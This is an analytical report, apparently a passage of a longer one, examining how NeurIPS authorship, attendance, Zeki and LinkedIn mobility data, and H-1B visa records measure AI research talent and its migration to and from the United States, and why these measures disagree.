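The US share of NeurIPS authors nearly halved between 2019 and 2025, but the number of authors at US institutions may have grown because the conference expanded. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and, according to the NeurIPS fact sheet, 5,290 in 2025. If the number of different authors per paper had stayed the same, US institutions would have had a third more authors in 2022 than in 2019, and twice as many by 2025. Chinese institutions would have had nearly five times as many in 2022 and more than twelve times as many in 2025.

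The true increases were probably larger, because author lists have grown longer. The Economist's 600 papers averaged 6.6 authors. For 2018, MacroPolo found 3,824 different authors on roughly 1,000 accepted papers, or 3.8 per paper. The average list that year was longer than 3.8 names, since some people wrote several papers, but probably not as long as 6.6. Longer lists can double the number of "top-tier researchers" in a few years even if the number of papers stays the same, and many of the added authors probably played minor roles.

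Treating changes in these shares as migration is misleading. In a 2020 article, MacroPolo considered what would happen if every researcher from China who studied or worked in the United States had to go home. The United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, so its share of the world total would fall from 59% to 42%, and China's would rise from 11% to 28%. MacroPolo found exactly these shares in 2022, but no such mass return had happened. Sheehan and Zhuang later found that 87 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers from the 2019 sample were still at US institutions in 2025. The shares had changed because NeurIPS had admitted thousands of new authors, many of whom had never left China.

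Mobility appears to have fallen. In 2022, 42% of authors worked outside the country of their first degree. MacroPolo describes this as 13 points lower than in 2019, which implies 55%, although the first edition gave 53%. Most of the fall reflects the larger number of Chinese-trained authors who had stayed in China. But authors trained elsewhere also seem to have become less mobile, because the published shares imply that the proportion of them working abroad fell from about half to 42%. New visa rules, the pandemic or better jobs at home might explain that change, but the shares alone are not enough to tell which.

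### Does acceptance mark the top 20%?

MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI research talent. The figure comes from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019. But that is the share of submitted papers accepted, not the share of researchers who had a paper accepted.

People who submit more papers are more likely to have at least one accepted. If each paper had an independent 21.6% chance of acceptance, someone with one submission would have a 22% chance of appearing among the authors, and someone with five would have a 70% chance. *The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020) reports that 15,920 researchers submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019. If the conference had about 3.8 different authors per accepted paper, as in 2018, about 5,400 of those researchers, or roughly a third, had a paper accepted.

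The people who submitted were a self-selected group. The same 5,400 authors would be about 15% of the 36,524 AI specialists that Element AI counted in 2019, but only about 0.3% of interface's 1.6 million AI workers in 2025, so it is unclear which population they are the top 20% of. The label also implies that everyone outside the group is less able, although engineers who never submit a paper have not been assessed.

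The NeurIPS 2022 acceptance rate depends on which papers are counted. MacroPolo gives 25.6%, which matches the 2,671 acceptances from 10,411 submissions listed in Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2022 Venue Overview*. The organisers' fact sheet for that year lists 2,905 acceptances from 9,634 full submissions and an acceptance rate of 20%, but those counts give a rate of 30%.

The standard for the elite tier has changed more. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that Chinese researchers rose from 10% of MacroPolo's most elite group (the top 2% or so) in 2019 to 26% in 2022, close to the American 28%. In its study of NeurIPS 2018, MacroPolo defined the elite as researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, a group of only 113 people. The organisers chose 184 main-track orals in 2022 but only 87 in 2025, although submissions had doubled. That definition would have been more than four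 times as selective in 2025 as in 2022, so a change in the elite's national make-up could come from the stricter threshold as easily as from a change in talent.

Accepted papers are probably better on average than rejected ones, and their author lists are a reasonable sample of people who do serious AI research. Treating these authors as a fixed percentile of ability is a problem, however, because the number of papers grew nearly fourfold in six years. The group is unlikely to have stayed equally select unless the number of excellent researchers grew as much.

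### Who gets the credit for a paper

In addition to its sample, The Economist counted the lead authors on all NeurIPS 2025 papers, so this count has no sampling error. It found 2,152 based in China and 1,810 in the United States, making 2025 the first year in which China led. The national figures add up to about 5,760, more than the 5,290 papers in the main track, so the count probably includes another track, such as datasets and benchmarks.

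Counting lead authors is one of several ways to credit papers to countries, and the method can affect how countries rank. For example, a conference might have three papers. The first has four authors in China: two at Tsinghua University, including the lead author, one at Zhejiang University and one at Alibaba. The second has two authors, both at Stanford. The third has a lead author at MIT and a co-author at Peking University.

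| Rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Every author counts once | 5 | 3 |
| Only the lead author counts | 1 | 2 |
| Every institution on a paper gets one full credit | 4 | 2 |
| Each paper has one credit, which its authors share equally | 1.5 | 1.5 |

China ranks first under two of the four counting rules, second under another and level under the fourth. Giving every institution on a paper a full credit favours countries where several institutions tend to write papers together. Fractional counting, which splits one credit among a paper's institutions, gives every paper the same weight. Counting lead authors also gives papers equal weight, but it mostly records where junior researchers work. In machine learning, the lead author is usually the student or young researcher who did most of the work, and the supervisor is listed last.

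The counting method can substantially change each country's share of papers. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy's chart of papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). When he gave each institution full credit for every paper it appeared on, mainland China had 44% of the credits among the top 50 institutions and the United States had 32%. When he used fractional counting, which splits the credit for each paper, China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%. Tsinghua University appeared on 332 papers but supplied the lead author for 174.

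The credit rule accounts for only part of the difference. The 44% and 32% are shares of the top 50 institutions, while the fractional shares seem to cover every institution. Counting only the largest institutions favours a country whose research is concentrated in a few very big universities. A table that applied both credit rules to the same set of institutions would show how much each choice contributes.

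Which country leads can also depend on whether all papers or only the most selective ones are counted. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions had about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers and US institutions about 30%. The shares were reversed for orals, which made up only 4% of papers.

Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), also of AI World, used the review platform OpenReview to find the institutions behind every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) concluded that China had become the largest contributor. The Economist's counts of lead authors and of a sample of all authors agree. But OpenReview takes affiliations from profiles that authors update themselves. *ICLR 2026 Affiliation Dataset*, a post by a user called stared, points out that an author's current job can therefore appear on every paper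 they ever wrote. The effect is small if analysts collect the data in the week of the conference, but it can ruin a historical series. If a researcher moved from Boston to Shanghai in 2024, her 2019 papers would be counted as Chinese and the series would not show her move. The dataset avoids this by taking affiliations from the title pages of 5,356 papers.

### Laboratories that publish less

The most serious bias in conference counts is that they underrepresent the companies that build most notable models but contribute few of the most-cited papers. The Economist acknowledges that America's leading talent increasingly works in secretive laboratories, while China's open-source culture may encourage researchers to publish. It adds that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. These factors raise China's share of the counts relative to its true stock of frontier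 talent.

The same problem seems to appear at ICLR 2026, where the South China Morning Post's list of prominent American companies includes Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Even a modest difference in publishing habits can badly distort a comparison between countries. Suppose the United States and China each had 1,000 frontier researchers. In the United States, 600 worked at secretive laboratories where one in ten has a NeurIPS paper in a given year, and 400 worked at universities where half do. In China, 200 worked at such laboratories and 800 at such universities. A count based on NeurIPS papers would include 260 researchers in the United States (60 + 200) and 420 in China (20 + 400), so China would appear to have about 60% more talent, although the totals are equal. If another 200 researchers in the United States moved from universities to secretive laboratories,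 the American count would drop to 180 without anyone leaving the country.

China leads the United States by 342 people in The Economist's 2025 count of lead authors. If one in ten researchers at secretive American laboratories would otherwise lead a NeurIPS paper each year, about 3,400 such researchers would be enough to close the gap. The leading American laboratories may well employ that many. The lead is therefore too small to settle which country has more frontier talent. This does not show that the United States is ahead, because some Chinese companies also keep their best work private.

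Secrecy can also change the apparent origins of the people in the data. The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions in 2025 had a Chinese first degree, but only 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese institution. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-5 list includes designers, marketing staff and leaders. If everyone with a Chinese degree were technical staff, and technical staff made up 43% of the list, the Chinese-trained share of technical staff would also be 35%. By contrast, half the researchers on a leaked list from Meta's new superintelligence laboratory were described as coming from China. Conference authors may not be typical of frontier staff, but these lists are too few and too different to show whether conference data overstate or understate the Chinese share.

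Publishing habits also affect apparent flows. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2019, and 28% by 2025. Someone who returns to a Chinese university has strong reasons to keep publishing, while a classmate who joins OpenAI may stop publishing and drop out of the data. The 28% figure would then overstate the share who returned, and the rise would reflect both more returns and more secrecy.

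### The 2026 boycott

In 2026 a political dispute put the NeurIPS series at risk. According to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), the organisers announced that they could not accept submissions from anyone on a US list of sanctioned entities. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) notes that the relevant database contains dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The China Association for Science and Technology called for a boycott, while the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers.

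NeurIPS reversed the decision after four days, apologised and explained that it had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The dispute continued. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that CAST said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to travel to the conference and would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when evaluating research funding. At least six scholars publicly declined invitations to help run the review process.

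If Chinese authorship falls at NeurIPS 2026, the boycott may be the cause rather than any change in talent. A steady figure would also be hard to interpret, because submissions might have grown without the dispute. Comparing NeurIPS with ICLR and other conferences of the same year would help. If the Chinese share falls only at NeurIPS, politics is the most likely explanation. The Economist projects that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. This assumes that the trend of the past decade continues, but the promotion rules and travel budgets behind it can change within a week.

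### What attendance figures record

Attendance is easier to count than authorship but is an even weaker measure of talent. A registrant might be a professor with three papers, a recruiter, or a student looking for a job. The NeurIPS fact sheet gives yearly totals but does not break them down by country or occupation.

| Year | Format | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Montreal | 8,648 |
| 2019 | Vancouver | 13,000 |
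| 2020 | Online | 22,823 |
| 2021 | Online | 17,091 |
| 2022 | New Orleans | 15,390 |
| 2023 | New Orleans | 16,382 |
| 2024 | Vancouver and online | 19,756 |
| 2025 | San Diego, Mexico City and online | 26,382 |

Attendance rose by 76% when the conference moved online in 2020 and had fallen by a third by the time it returned in person in 2022. The field did not shrink by a third in those two years. Attending online requires no flights, hotel or visa, so it attracts people who would never have travelled, and someone who watches a single talk from home counts the same as someone who presents a paper. Stanford HAI's AI Index has carried a similar series for the main AI conferences, but it relies on the organisers' figures, so the move online and back distorts that series too.

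Attendance doubled between 2019 and 2025, while the number of accepted papers nearly quadrupled. This is partly because venue capacity limits attendance, whereas a conference can accept as many papers as it has space to display.

The 2025 total includes about 24,500 registrations in San Diego, 463 in Mexico City and 2,366 online. These add up to 27,329, nearly 950 more than the total, perhaps because some people registered twice or the San Diego figure is rough. Mexico City accounted for less than 2% of registrations, so the extra site can have made little difference to who took part. Praas, Spanz and colleagues also mention a satellite event in Copenhagen, which the fact sheet does not list. Researchers who went there instead of San Diego may be missing from the total, even if they had papers in the conference.

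NeurIPS is rationing places at its 2026 conference. The main meeting starts in Sydney on 6 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) guarantees exactly one registration for each accepted paper in its core tracks, reserved for a designated presenter. Other co-authors must compete with the general public for places. People who miss out can join the waiting list for only one site, and the organisers partly randomise its order. If too many presenters want the same site, the organisers allocate places there by a randomised process that considers need and preference.

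Under these rules, the number of people at each site mostly reflects the size of the venue. A rise in attendance in Paris next year could mean the organisers had hired a larger hall. The rules also widen the gap between authors and attendees, because a paper with seven authors has only one guaranteed place. Presenters cannot swap places with a colleague once the organisers finalise allocations, so a late visa refusal could leave a paper without a presenter.

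Visa problems can also change the national mix of attendees. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese review of the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, says in its headline that Chinese researchers submitted the most papers but could not get to the most sessions. The introduction attributes this to visas and adds that the China Computer Federation's downgrade of the conference had not reduced Chinese submissions. For example, if 40% of a conference's presenters came from China and 30% of them could not travel, compared with 5% of everyone else, China would account for 28 of every 85 presenters who arrived, or 33%. A count of attendees would then understate China's share by seven points, while a count of authors would be unaffected.

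Travel costs can also keep researchers with little funding from attending, and the loss of CAST's travel grants could keep some Chinese authors away from Sydney even if their papers appear. Registration figures by country would help measure these barriers if analysts could compare them with the author lists for the same conference. Author lists are the better source for estimating a country's stock of AI researchers because they include people who could not attend.

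## Measures of researchers moving to and from the United States, and why they disagree

Conference counts show how a country's share of authors changes, but shares can shift without anyone moving. Measuring migration requires following individuals across borders, and analysts who try this get very different results. The figure news outlets repeated most in 2026 comes from Stanford HAI's index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. LinkedIn's data in the same index show the country still gaining AI talent, perhaps faster than the year before.

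### Where the 89% comes from

The index takes the figure from Zeki, the London data company that supplies its counts of AI authors and inventors. Zeki had identified 658,000 such people outside China, and its data for Stanford HAI cover 21 countries.

The claim changed as it spread. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's own news summary, and Fortune (2026) both called the group "AI scholars", although Zeki's records include company staff as well as academics. The Next Web (2026) made a different claim, that 80% of the decline since 2017 had happened in the last year. Fudan University described an 89% drop in net inflows from a peak in 2017.

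Fudan's version is wrong about the peak but probably right that the figure is a net one. The index defines mobility as net flow and gives no separate count of arrivals, and the web version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), pairs the 89% claim with a chart of net flows. That chart has the United States at 26.0 in 2025, after a peak of 324.6 in 2022. It labels only the last point on each line, so the values for 2017 and 2024 have to come from the percentages:

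2017 value = 26.0 / (1 − 0.89) ≈ 236

2024 value = 26.0 / (1 − 0.80) = 130

Because the percentages are rounded, the 2017 value could be anywhere from 226 to 248, and the 2024 value from 127 to 133. Under The Next Web's version, the 2024 value would be about 194.

If the headline does rest on net flow, "moving to" is the wrong phrase. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people a month arrived in 2017 and 764 left, the net gain would be 236 a month. If 900 arrived and 874 left each month in 2025, the net gain would be 26, a fall of 89%, although arrivals had dropped by only 10%. Net flow can also fall by more than 100%, by turning negative, which the number of arrivals cannot do.

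Starting the comparison in 2017 also hides a rise in net flow, which grew by more than a third by 2022 and then fell by 92%.

### How many people that is

The chart labels its values as 12-month rolling averages but gives no unit. The unit is almost certainly people per month, because all 21 final labels are multiples of one twelfth, rounded to two decimals, as they would be if Zeki had counted whole people over a year and divided by 12. Canada's −7.08, for example, is −85/12. The unit cannot be thousands of people, as it is on the index's chart of stocks, because the United States would then have gained 312,000 people in a year, more than its entire stock.

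| Country | Label for 2025 | Net flow over a year | Stock | Net flow as a share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.00 | +312 | 220,520 | +0.14% |
| United Kingdom | 5.17 | +62 | 34,370 | +0.18% |
| Germany | −2.42 | −29 | 48,520 | −0.06% |
| Canada | −7.08 | −85 | 31,450 | −0.27% |
| India | −16.92 | −203 | 50,460 | −0.40% |

These flows are small relative to the stocks. ThePrint reported India's −16.9 as a brain drain, without giving a unit, but it amounts to a net loss of about 200 people a year from a stock of more than 50,000. The fall in the US net gain from 130 people a month to 26 cuts the annual gain from 1,560 to 312, a difference of 0.6% of the US stock. The fall could still matter a great deal if the missing people were among the most able, but Zeki's published totals are not broken down by ability.

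The 21 net flows add up to a gain of just four people a year. Moves between the 21 countries cancel out in this sum, so a result near zero suggests that the chart includes hardly any moves to or from other countries. Zeki's national stocks also suggest this, because they add up to only about 523,000 of the 658,000 people. The other 135,000 or so must live elsewhere or have no known location.

The missing countries include China, where many NeurIPS authors at US institutions earned their first degrees. If the chart works as its total suggests, it does not count researchers who move from Beijing to Boston as arrivals, or those who return to Beijing as departures. The 89% could therefore leave out changes in one of the world's most important flows of AI researchers.

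Most of the American gain may instead have come from India. If so, the headline largely describes a drop in net movement from India to the United States. The chart plots the two countries on separate scales, with the US axis running up to 350 and the Indian one down to −350, and India's line rises back towards zero as the American one falls. In interface's profile data, however, the Indian-trained share of the US AI workforce rose over roughly the same period. Both could be true, because interface counts a much broader group, and many Indian students who arrived years ago are only now taking their first AI jobs.

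### LinkedIn's two answers

LinkedIn counts a migration when a member changes the location on their profile. It subtracts departures from arrivals, divides the result by the country's membership at the end of the year and multiplies by 10,000. Stanford HAI's ranking of countries for 2025 puts the US net gain of AI talent at 1.22 per 10,000 members. The appendix uses 1.07 as its US example, probably the figure from the previous edition.

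Converting the rate into a number of people requires the number of US members, but the appendix gives only the worldwide total of 1.3 billion. Every 100 million US members would mean a net gain of 12,200 people. The OECD includes a country only if coverage reaches 40% of its labour force, which would imply at least 68 million US members and a net gain of at least 8,300 people. That minimum is more than 26 times Zeki's figure of 312.

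LinkedIn defines AI talent far more broadly than Zeki does, so it is fairer to compare their gains as a share of each stock. AI talent makes up 88 in every 10,000 US LinkedIn members (0.88%), so a net gain of 1.22 per 10,000 is about 1.4% of the stock, ten times Zeki's 0.14%. The consulting firm BCG (2025) put the net inflow of foreign AI workers at 32,000 over three years, against a US pool of 488,000. That averages 2.2% a year, although the count covers only foreign workers and so may leave out Americans who went abroad. Zeki's own peak in 2022, about 3,900 people over a year, would be 1.8% of the 2025 stock. The rates of gain from the three sources were roughly similar until Zeki's fell sharply.

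LinkedIn's number is uncertain, however, because the index gives two different sets of values for 2025. One set appears in a chart ranking the top 15 countries, and the other in a chart of each country's values from 2021 to 2025.

| Country | Ranking for 2025 | Last point of the 2021–25 series |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 5.23 | 7.76 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.40 | 6.52 |
| Australia | 1.79 | 1.77 |
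| Canada | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| United States | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Cyprus | 0.62 | 2.93 |
| Germany | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| Ireland | not in the top 15, so at most 0.17 | 2.48 |

No change of scale could reconcile the ranking and the series, because some countries have higher figures in the ranking and others in the series. The notes beneath the charts do not explain the difference. One chart may cover a full year and the other a shorter period, or LinkedIn may have used different definitions. If 1.07 is the previous year's figure, the US rate rose by 14% in one chart and fell by 14% in the other.

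Even so, neither value is close to an 80% fall. LinkedIn and Zeki also disagree about the direction of movement in other countries. Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore all gained AI talent in both of LinkedIn's charts but lost authors and inventors in Zeki's. Both sources can be right, because a country can attract engineers while its researchers leave, but the difference shows that one group's flow is a poor guide to another's.

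### Europe, and the 19% fall

Pal and colleagues report that more AI talent now moves from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, for the first time in years. The United States could still have a net gain overall, for example by gaining more people from India than it loses to Europe. The net direction can also reverse after a small change if the two flows are nearly equal. If 5,050 people moved from Europe to the United States one year and 4,950 moved the other way, and the numbers swapped the next year, the direction would reverse although each flow had changed by only about 2%. Pal and colleagues give no figure with this claim, so it is hard to tell whether the change was large.

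Zeki's data provide only a weak check on whether Europe is gaining researchers from the United States. The ten European countries Zeki covers gained a combined 51 people in 2025, mostly because of the United Kingdom. On these figures, any gain from the United States was either small or offset by other losses.

Pal and colleagues also cite Revelio data in which the share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. The denominator is presumably people who changed jobs, since 6% of all American workers would be around ten million people. If so, the share can double without any more people leaving. For example, if three out of 100 job changers go abroad, the share is 3%, but it rises to 6% if a weaker job market cuts the number of job changers to 50 and three still go abroad.

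The other widely quoted fall comes from BCG (2026), which found that international moves by "research talent" dropped by 19% in 2025. That figure covers moves between any two countries by people with a doctorate in any field. BCG also reports a 12% worldwide fall for AI talent, a group that includes anyone with at least one skill from a list that includes data science and Apache Hadoop (software for processing large datasets).

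The US share of research moves rose by 1.2 percentage points. If the United States had previously received 20% of these moves, its arrivals would have fallen by about 14%, less than the world total. In AI, the United States lost some of its share, so its arrivals must have fallen by more than 12%. For arrivals to have fallen by 80%, a US share of 20% would have had to shrink to 4.5%, whereas BCG concludes that the United States is no longer extending its lead. If BCG is even roughly right, the 80% figure cannot describe arrivals in any group as broad as BCG's.

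BCG's figures are sensitive to method. Its previous edition, with data through August 2025, found an 8.5% fall in moves by all highly skilled people, or about 220,000 fewer movers. The next edition found an 11.6% fall, or about 430,000 fewer. The totals behind these percentages are about 2.6 million and 3.7 million moves, although BCG's tracked population grew by only 3% between editions. The earlier count may have covered less than a full year, or the refreshed method may detect more moves.

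### How a changed affiliation becomes a move

Profile data record a move when someone edits a job or location. Analysts can also detect moves from papers, which list their authors' institutions. If a researcher's papers list a Toronto address until 2022 and a Boston one from 2023, an analyst infers that she moved in about 2023. Researchers who study scientific migration have used this method for years and have documented its errors.

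*The demography of the peripatetic researcher* (2019), a study of highly mobile scholars, used only each author's main affiliation and warned that it does not always match their actual location. For example, a professor in Boston who spends a term in Paris may list a French university on two papers. A rule that counted every change in listed affiliation would record a move to France and another back.

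*Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* (2020) avoids this by counting a move only when the country that appears most often on a researcher's papers changes from one year to another. This rule doesn't count the professor's visit, because most of her papers still list Boston. But it can also record real moves late. If she moved to Paris for good in January 2025, most of her papers that year might still list Boston because they describe work done there, and the move would not be counted until 2026.

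The analyst also has to decide which papers belong to the same person, and mistakes here can create or erase moves. Suppose two researchers named Wei Zhang, one in Toronto and one in Boston, publish in alternate years. If a database merges them, it will show one person moving back and forth every year. Conversely, if one Wei Zhang moves from Toronto to Boston, the database may record her as two people who never moved.

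Databases rarely merge different people into one author identity, but these errors can matter because moves are rare too. *Return migration of German-affiliated researchers* (2021) reports that 1.7% of the author identities in Scopus, a large database of papers, may combine more than one person. That would be 1,700 of every 100,000 identities. If 2% of researchers moved abroad in a year, there would be 2,000 real moves per 100,000. If one in five merged identities produced a false move, the 340 false moves would make the count 17% too high. The study therefore re-examined records with unusually many countries or papers and separated people whom the database had wrongly combined.

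Splitting one researcher into two identities tends to lower the count of movers, because matching programs often use affiliation as evidence that two papers share an author. *International Scientific Migration and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012) checked 100 author identities for splitting and warned that people who change institutions are especially likely to be split. *The many faces of mobility* (2018) used a program that considers affiliations and accepted that its results would underestimate mobility. It tested the program against ORCID, a register in which scientists list their own education and jobs.

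A constant rate of such errors would distort the level of a series but could not make it collapse. False moves from merged names also partly cancel out in a net flow, because a person who seems to go back and forth adds about as many arrivals as departures. Splitting one person's papers between two records is more worrying for recent years. If a newly arrived researcher has only one paper at her new address, a program may not link it to her earlier work until she has published several more with her old co-authors. Her move would then be missing from this year's data but appear in next year's.

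It is unclear how much of this applies to Zeki, which takes career histories from the open web and uses papers to identify people's specialisms. Zeki must match each person's papers to the right career page, but its description in the index does not explain how. If it also relies on papers for some people's locations, it could miss moves to laboratories that keep their research secret. An engineer who leaves a Canadian university for a San Francisco laboratory that rarely publishes could still be listed in Canada years later. If such cases have become more common since 2022, they would lower the US figure.

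### How a reporting lag can produce a collapse

According to Stanford HAI's appendix, when someone's latest job has no end date or their record stops before 2025, Zeki assumes they still live at their last known residency. This is sensible for estimating a stock, since most people who have not updated a profile have not moved. In a measure of flow, however, anyone who has moved without updating their profile counts as having stayed.

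In a hypothetical country, 10,000 researchers arrive and 8,000 leave every year, so the true net flow is always 2,000. By the end of the year in which they move, 60% of arrivals and 70% of departures appear in the data, and the rest appear by the end of the next year. The first release for any year therefore has 6,000 arrivals and 5,600 departures, a net flow of 400.

| Year of the move | Net flow in data from the end of 2024 | Net flow in data from the end of 2025 |
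|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 2025 | – | 400 |

An analyst working at the end of 2025 would report that net flow had fallen by 80% in a year, and one working at the end of 2024 would have reported the same fall for the year before. The actual flows did not change in either year, as comparing the two first releases (400 and 400) correctly shows. If the first releases had included 60% of both arrivals and departures, the apparent fall would have been only 40%. Net flow is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest gap in how quickly arrivals and departures appear in the data has a large effect on it.

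Arrivals may take longer than departures to appear in Zeki's data. Zeki adds people only after they have contributed to a paper, dataset or model. A student who moved from Delhi to Pittsburgh in 2025 may first publish in 2027, and only then would her 2025 move appear in the data. People who leave the United States for a senior job abroad are more likely to have published already. The figures for the latest years would then leave out many of the youngest arrivals but include most of the departures.

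Zeki's earlier publications offer a rough test for a reporting lag. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) announced its annual report in April 2025. According to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025), the US series in that report had already fallen to break-even, with as many people leaving as arriving. But the later data behind the index imply a net gain of about 130 people a month in 2024 and 26 a month in 2025. Unless the US net flow dipped and recovered in between, the later data put it well above zero in early 2025. A reporting lag would produce this kind of upward revision to the most recent points in a series.

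The figures aren't directly comparable because Zeki changed the population it covered. The 2025 report covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries, while the index covered 658,000 people in 21 countries. HRTech Cube reported that the 2024 edition covered 140,000 people. But dropping most countries would probably lower the net gain of the country that attracts the most researchers, so the narrower country coverage is unlikely to explain the rise in the series.

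In its April 2025 release, Zeki predicted that the United States would no longer be the destination of choice that year, and that India would become a consumer of top AI talent instead of a provider. In the later data, the United States had by far the largest net gain of the 21 countries in 2025, and India had the largest net loss. Lag in Zeki's data may explain the error, since extending a trend whose latest points are incomplete tends to produce a forecast of reversal.

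Part of the decline may still be real. The 2024 value had at least some months longer to fill in, and at about 130 it was still 60% below the 2022 peak. Tech.co reports that Zeki's series began falling in late 2022, so the 2025 cuts to American research funding can't have started the decline, but the timing fits a change in corporate hiring. According to DIGIT, the top 15 US AI companies hired more than 3,000 software engineers a month in 2020, but hiring gave way to layoffs after 2023. BCG's 2025 report also gives a reason for narrow measures to fall more than broad ones. BCG expected new immigration policies to have little near-term effect on the general AI workforce, but thought that, combined with research cuts, they could significantly affect the small group of top researchers who come through American universities.

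The fall from 2022 to 2024 is therefore much better supported than the fall of 80% since then.

### Tests that would show whether the fall is real

The most direct test is to recalculate the 2024 figure using only the profile updates and papers available at the end of 2024. If that figure was also around 26, the series has not fallen in the last year. If it was around 130, the 80% fall is probably real. Zeki could do this easily if it keeps dated copies of its data.

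The same exercise would give a correction for the latest year. Insurers do this when customers file claims late, estimating a year's total claims from how incomplete earlier years were at the same stage. In the example above, past releases would show that 60% of arrivals and 70% of departures usually appear in the first year. Dividing 6,000 by 0.6 and 5,600 by 0.7 recovers 10,000 arrivals, 8,000 departures and the true net flow of 2,000. The correction has to treat arrivals and departures separately, so Zeki would need to publish both. Those figures would also show whether "moving to" was an accurate description.

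Moves within the United States would make a useful comparison. A researcher who moves from Seattle to Austin is about as slow to update a profile as one who comes from London, but immigration policy does not affect her move. If recorded moves between American cities among Zeki's authors also fell by most of their value in 2025, the likely cause would be late updates or a frozen job market. If they held steady while arrivals from abroad fell sharply, it would be hard to attribute the fall in arrivals to either of those causes.

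Another check is to follow a fixed group, such as everyone who had published by 2020, so that new authors do not add old moves to the series. This would remove the delay caused by students who have not published yet, but the group would age and probably move less each year.

Checking a sample of profiles by hand could easily miss errors large enough to change the result. About 303,000 of Zeki's authors and inventors live in the other 20 countries. If one in 1,000 of them had moved to the United States in 2025 without the data showing it, counting them would roughly double the recorded net gain of 312. An analyst who checked 1,000 people would find one such case on average and could easily find none. Government visa records avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone updating a profile.

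## Visa records and the stay rates of foreign PhD graduates

Government immigration records come closest to a full count of arrivals, because most foreigners need official permission before they can start work in a new country. They record nationality directly, so researchers don't need a proxy for origin, and they include legal status, employer and dates. In the United States, Pew Research Center used a freedom of information request to obtain the country of birth, education, occupation and salary of workers with approved H-1B applications from 2000 to 2023.

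Visa records can overcount talent because they track applications, and one person may need a dozen over a career. The forms also have no box for AI research.

### What an H-1B approval counts

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled temporary workers. An employer files a petition for a named worker with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), and the worker can get a visa or change status only after USCIS approves the petition. The law allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from this cap.

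The latest official totals come from USCIS's *Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a report to Congress covering the years to 30 September 2025.

| Fiscal year | Petitions filed | Petitions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 398,269 | 407,071 |
| 2022 | 474,301 | 442,043 |
| 2023 | 386,584 | 386,340 |
| 2024 | 427,091 | 399,402 |
| 2025 | 456,725 | 328,185 |

H-1B approvals in 2025 were nearly four times the cap because employers also file petitions to extend a worker's stay, hire someone from another company or amend an earlier petition. USCIS warns that approvals can therefore exceed the number of people. New India Abroad reports 114,806 approvals for initial employment and 68,167 for changes of employer, which leaves about 145,000 for everything else. Only the initial-employment figure is close to a count of new H-1B workers.

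Slower processing probably explains much of the 18% fall in approved petitions for skilled workers between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Filings rose by 7%, and USCIS denied fewer than 3% of petitions. More than half of the fall came in a single quarter, October to December 2024, when USCIS approved 47,821 petitions, compared with 87,018 a year earlier. Immi-USA's *USCIS Denial Rates and Processing Times in FY 2025* gives a processing time of 3.6 months for temporary-worker petitions, up from 2.3. At about 38,000 filings a month, an extra 1.3 months would push roughly 49,000 decisions into the following year, and the total fall was 71,000. Government records can therefore lag behind the actual inflow too.

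Registrations for the H-1B lottery, which allocates the capped places, are even further from a headcount. According to National Law Review's *USCIS Data Shows Drop in H-1B Registrations This Year*, employers submitted 470,342 eligible registrations for fiscal year 2025 on behalf of about 442,000 people. Registrations fell sharply from the year before, but the number of people barely changed. USCIS had started selecting people instead of registrations, so entering the same person several times no longer improved the odds.

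The cap also hides changes in demand. With 442,000 people competing for 85,000 places, employers could still fill every place even if half of those people lost interest in the United States.

### Finding AI workers in employer records

USCIS publishes H-1B approvals by employer, so one can at least look up the companies that build frontier systems. The National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025) lists 4,644 approvals for initial employment at Amazon, 1,555 at Meta, 1,394 at Microsoft and 1,050 at Google. These four companies took the top four places for the first time, and the foundation links their hiring to their spending on AI.

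The link is plausible, but the four companies together had only 7.5% of initial approvals, and the records do not show how many of these 8,643 people work on AI. An Amazon engineer may write warehouse software, and Google's total would include both an accountant and a researcher training its largest models if they had H-1Bs. Employer data are more useful for a company that does little except build AI models, although its total would still omit employees who are citizens or permanent residents.

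The Labor Department also publishes data on the applications in which employers state the wage and working conditions for an H-1B job. The data include job titles and work sites, so an analyst could search for "machine learning research scientist", but this would miss laboratory staff whose title is "member of technical staff". One application can also cover several workers, and an employer can have an application certified and then hire nobody.

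### The other routes

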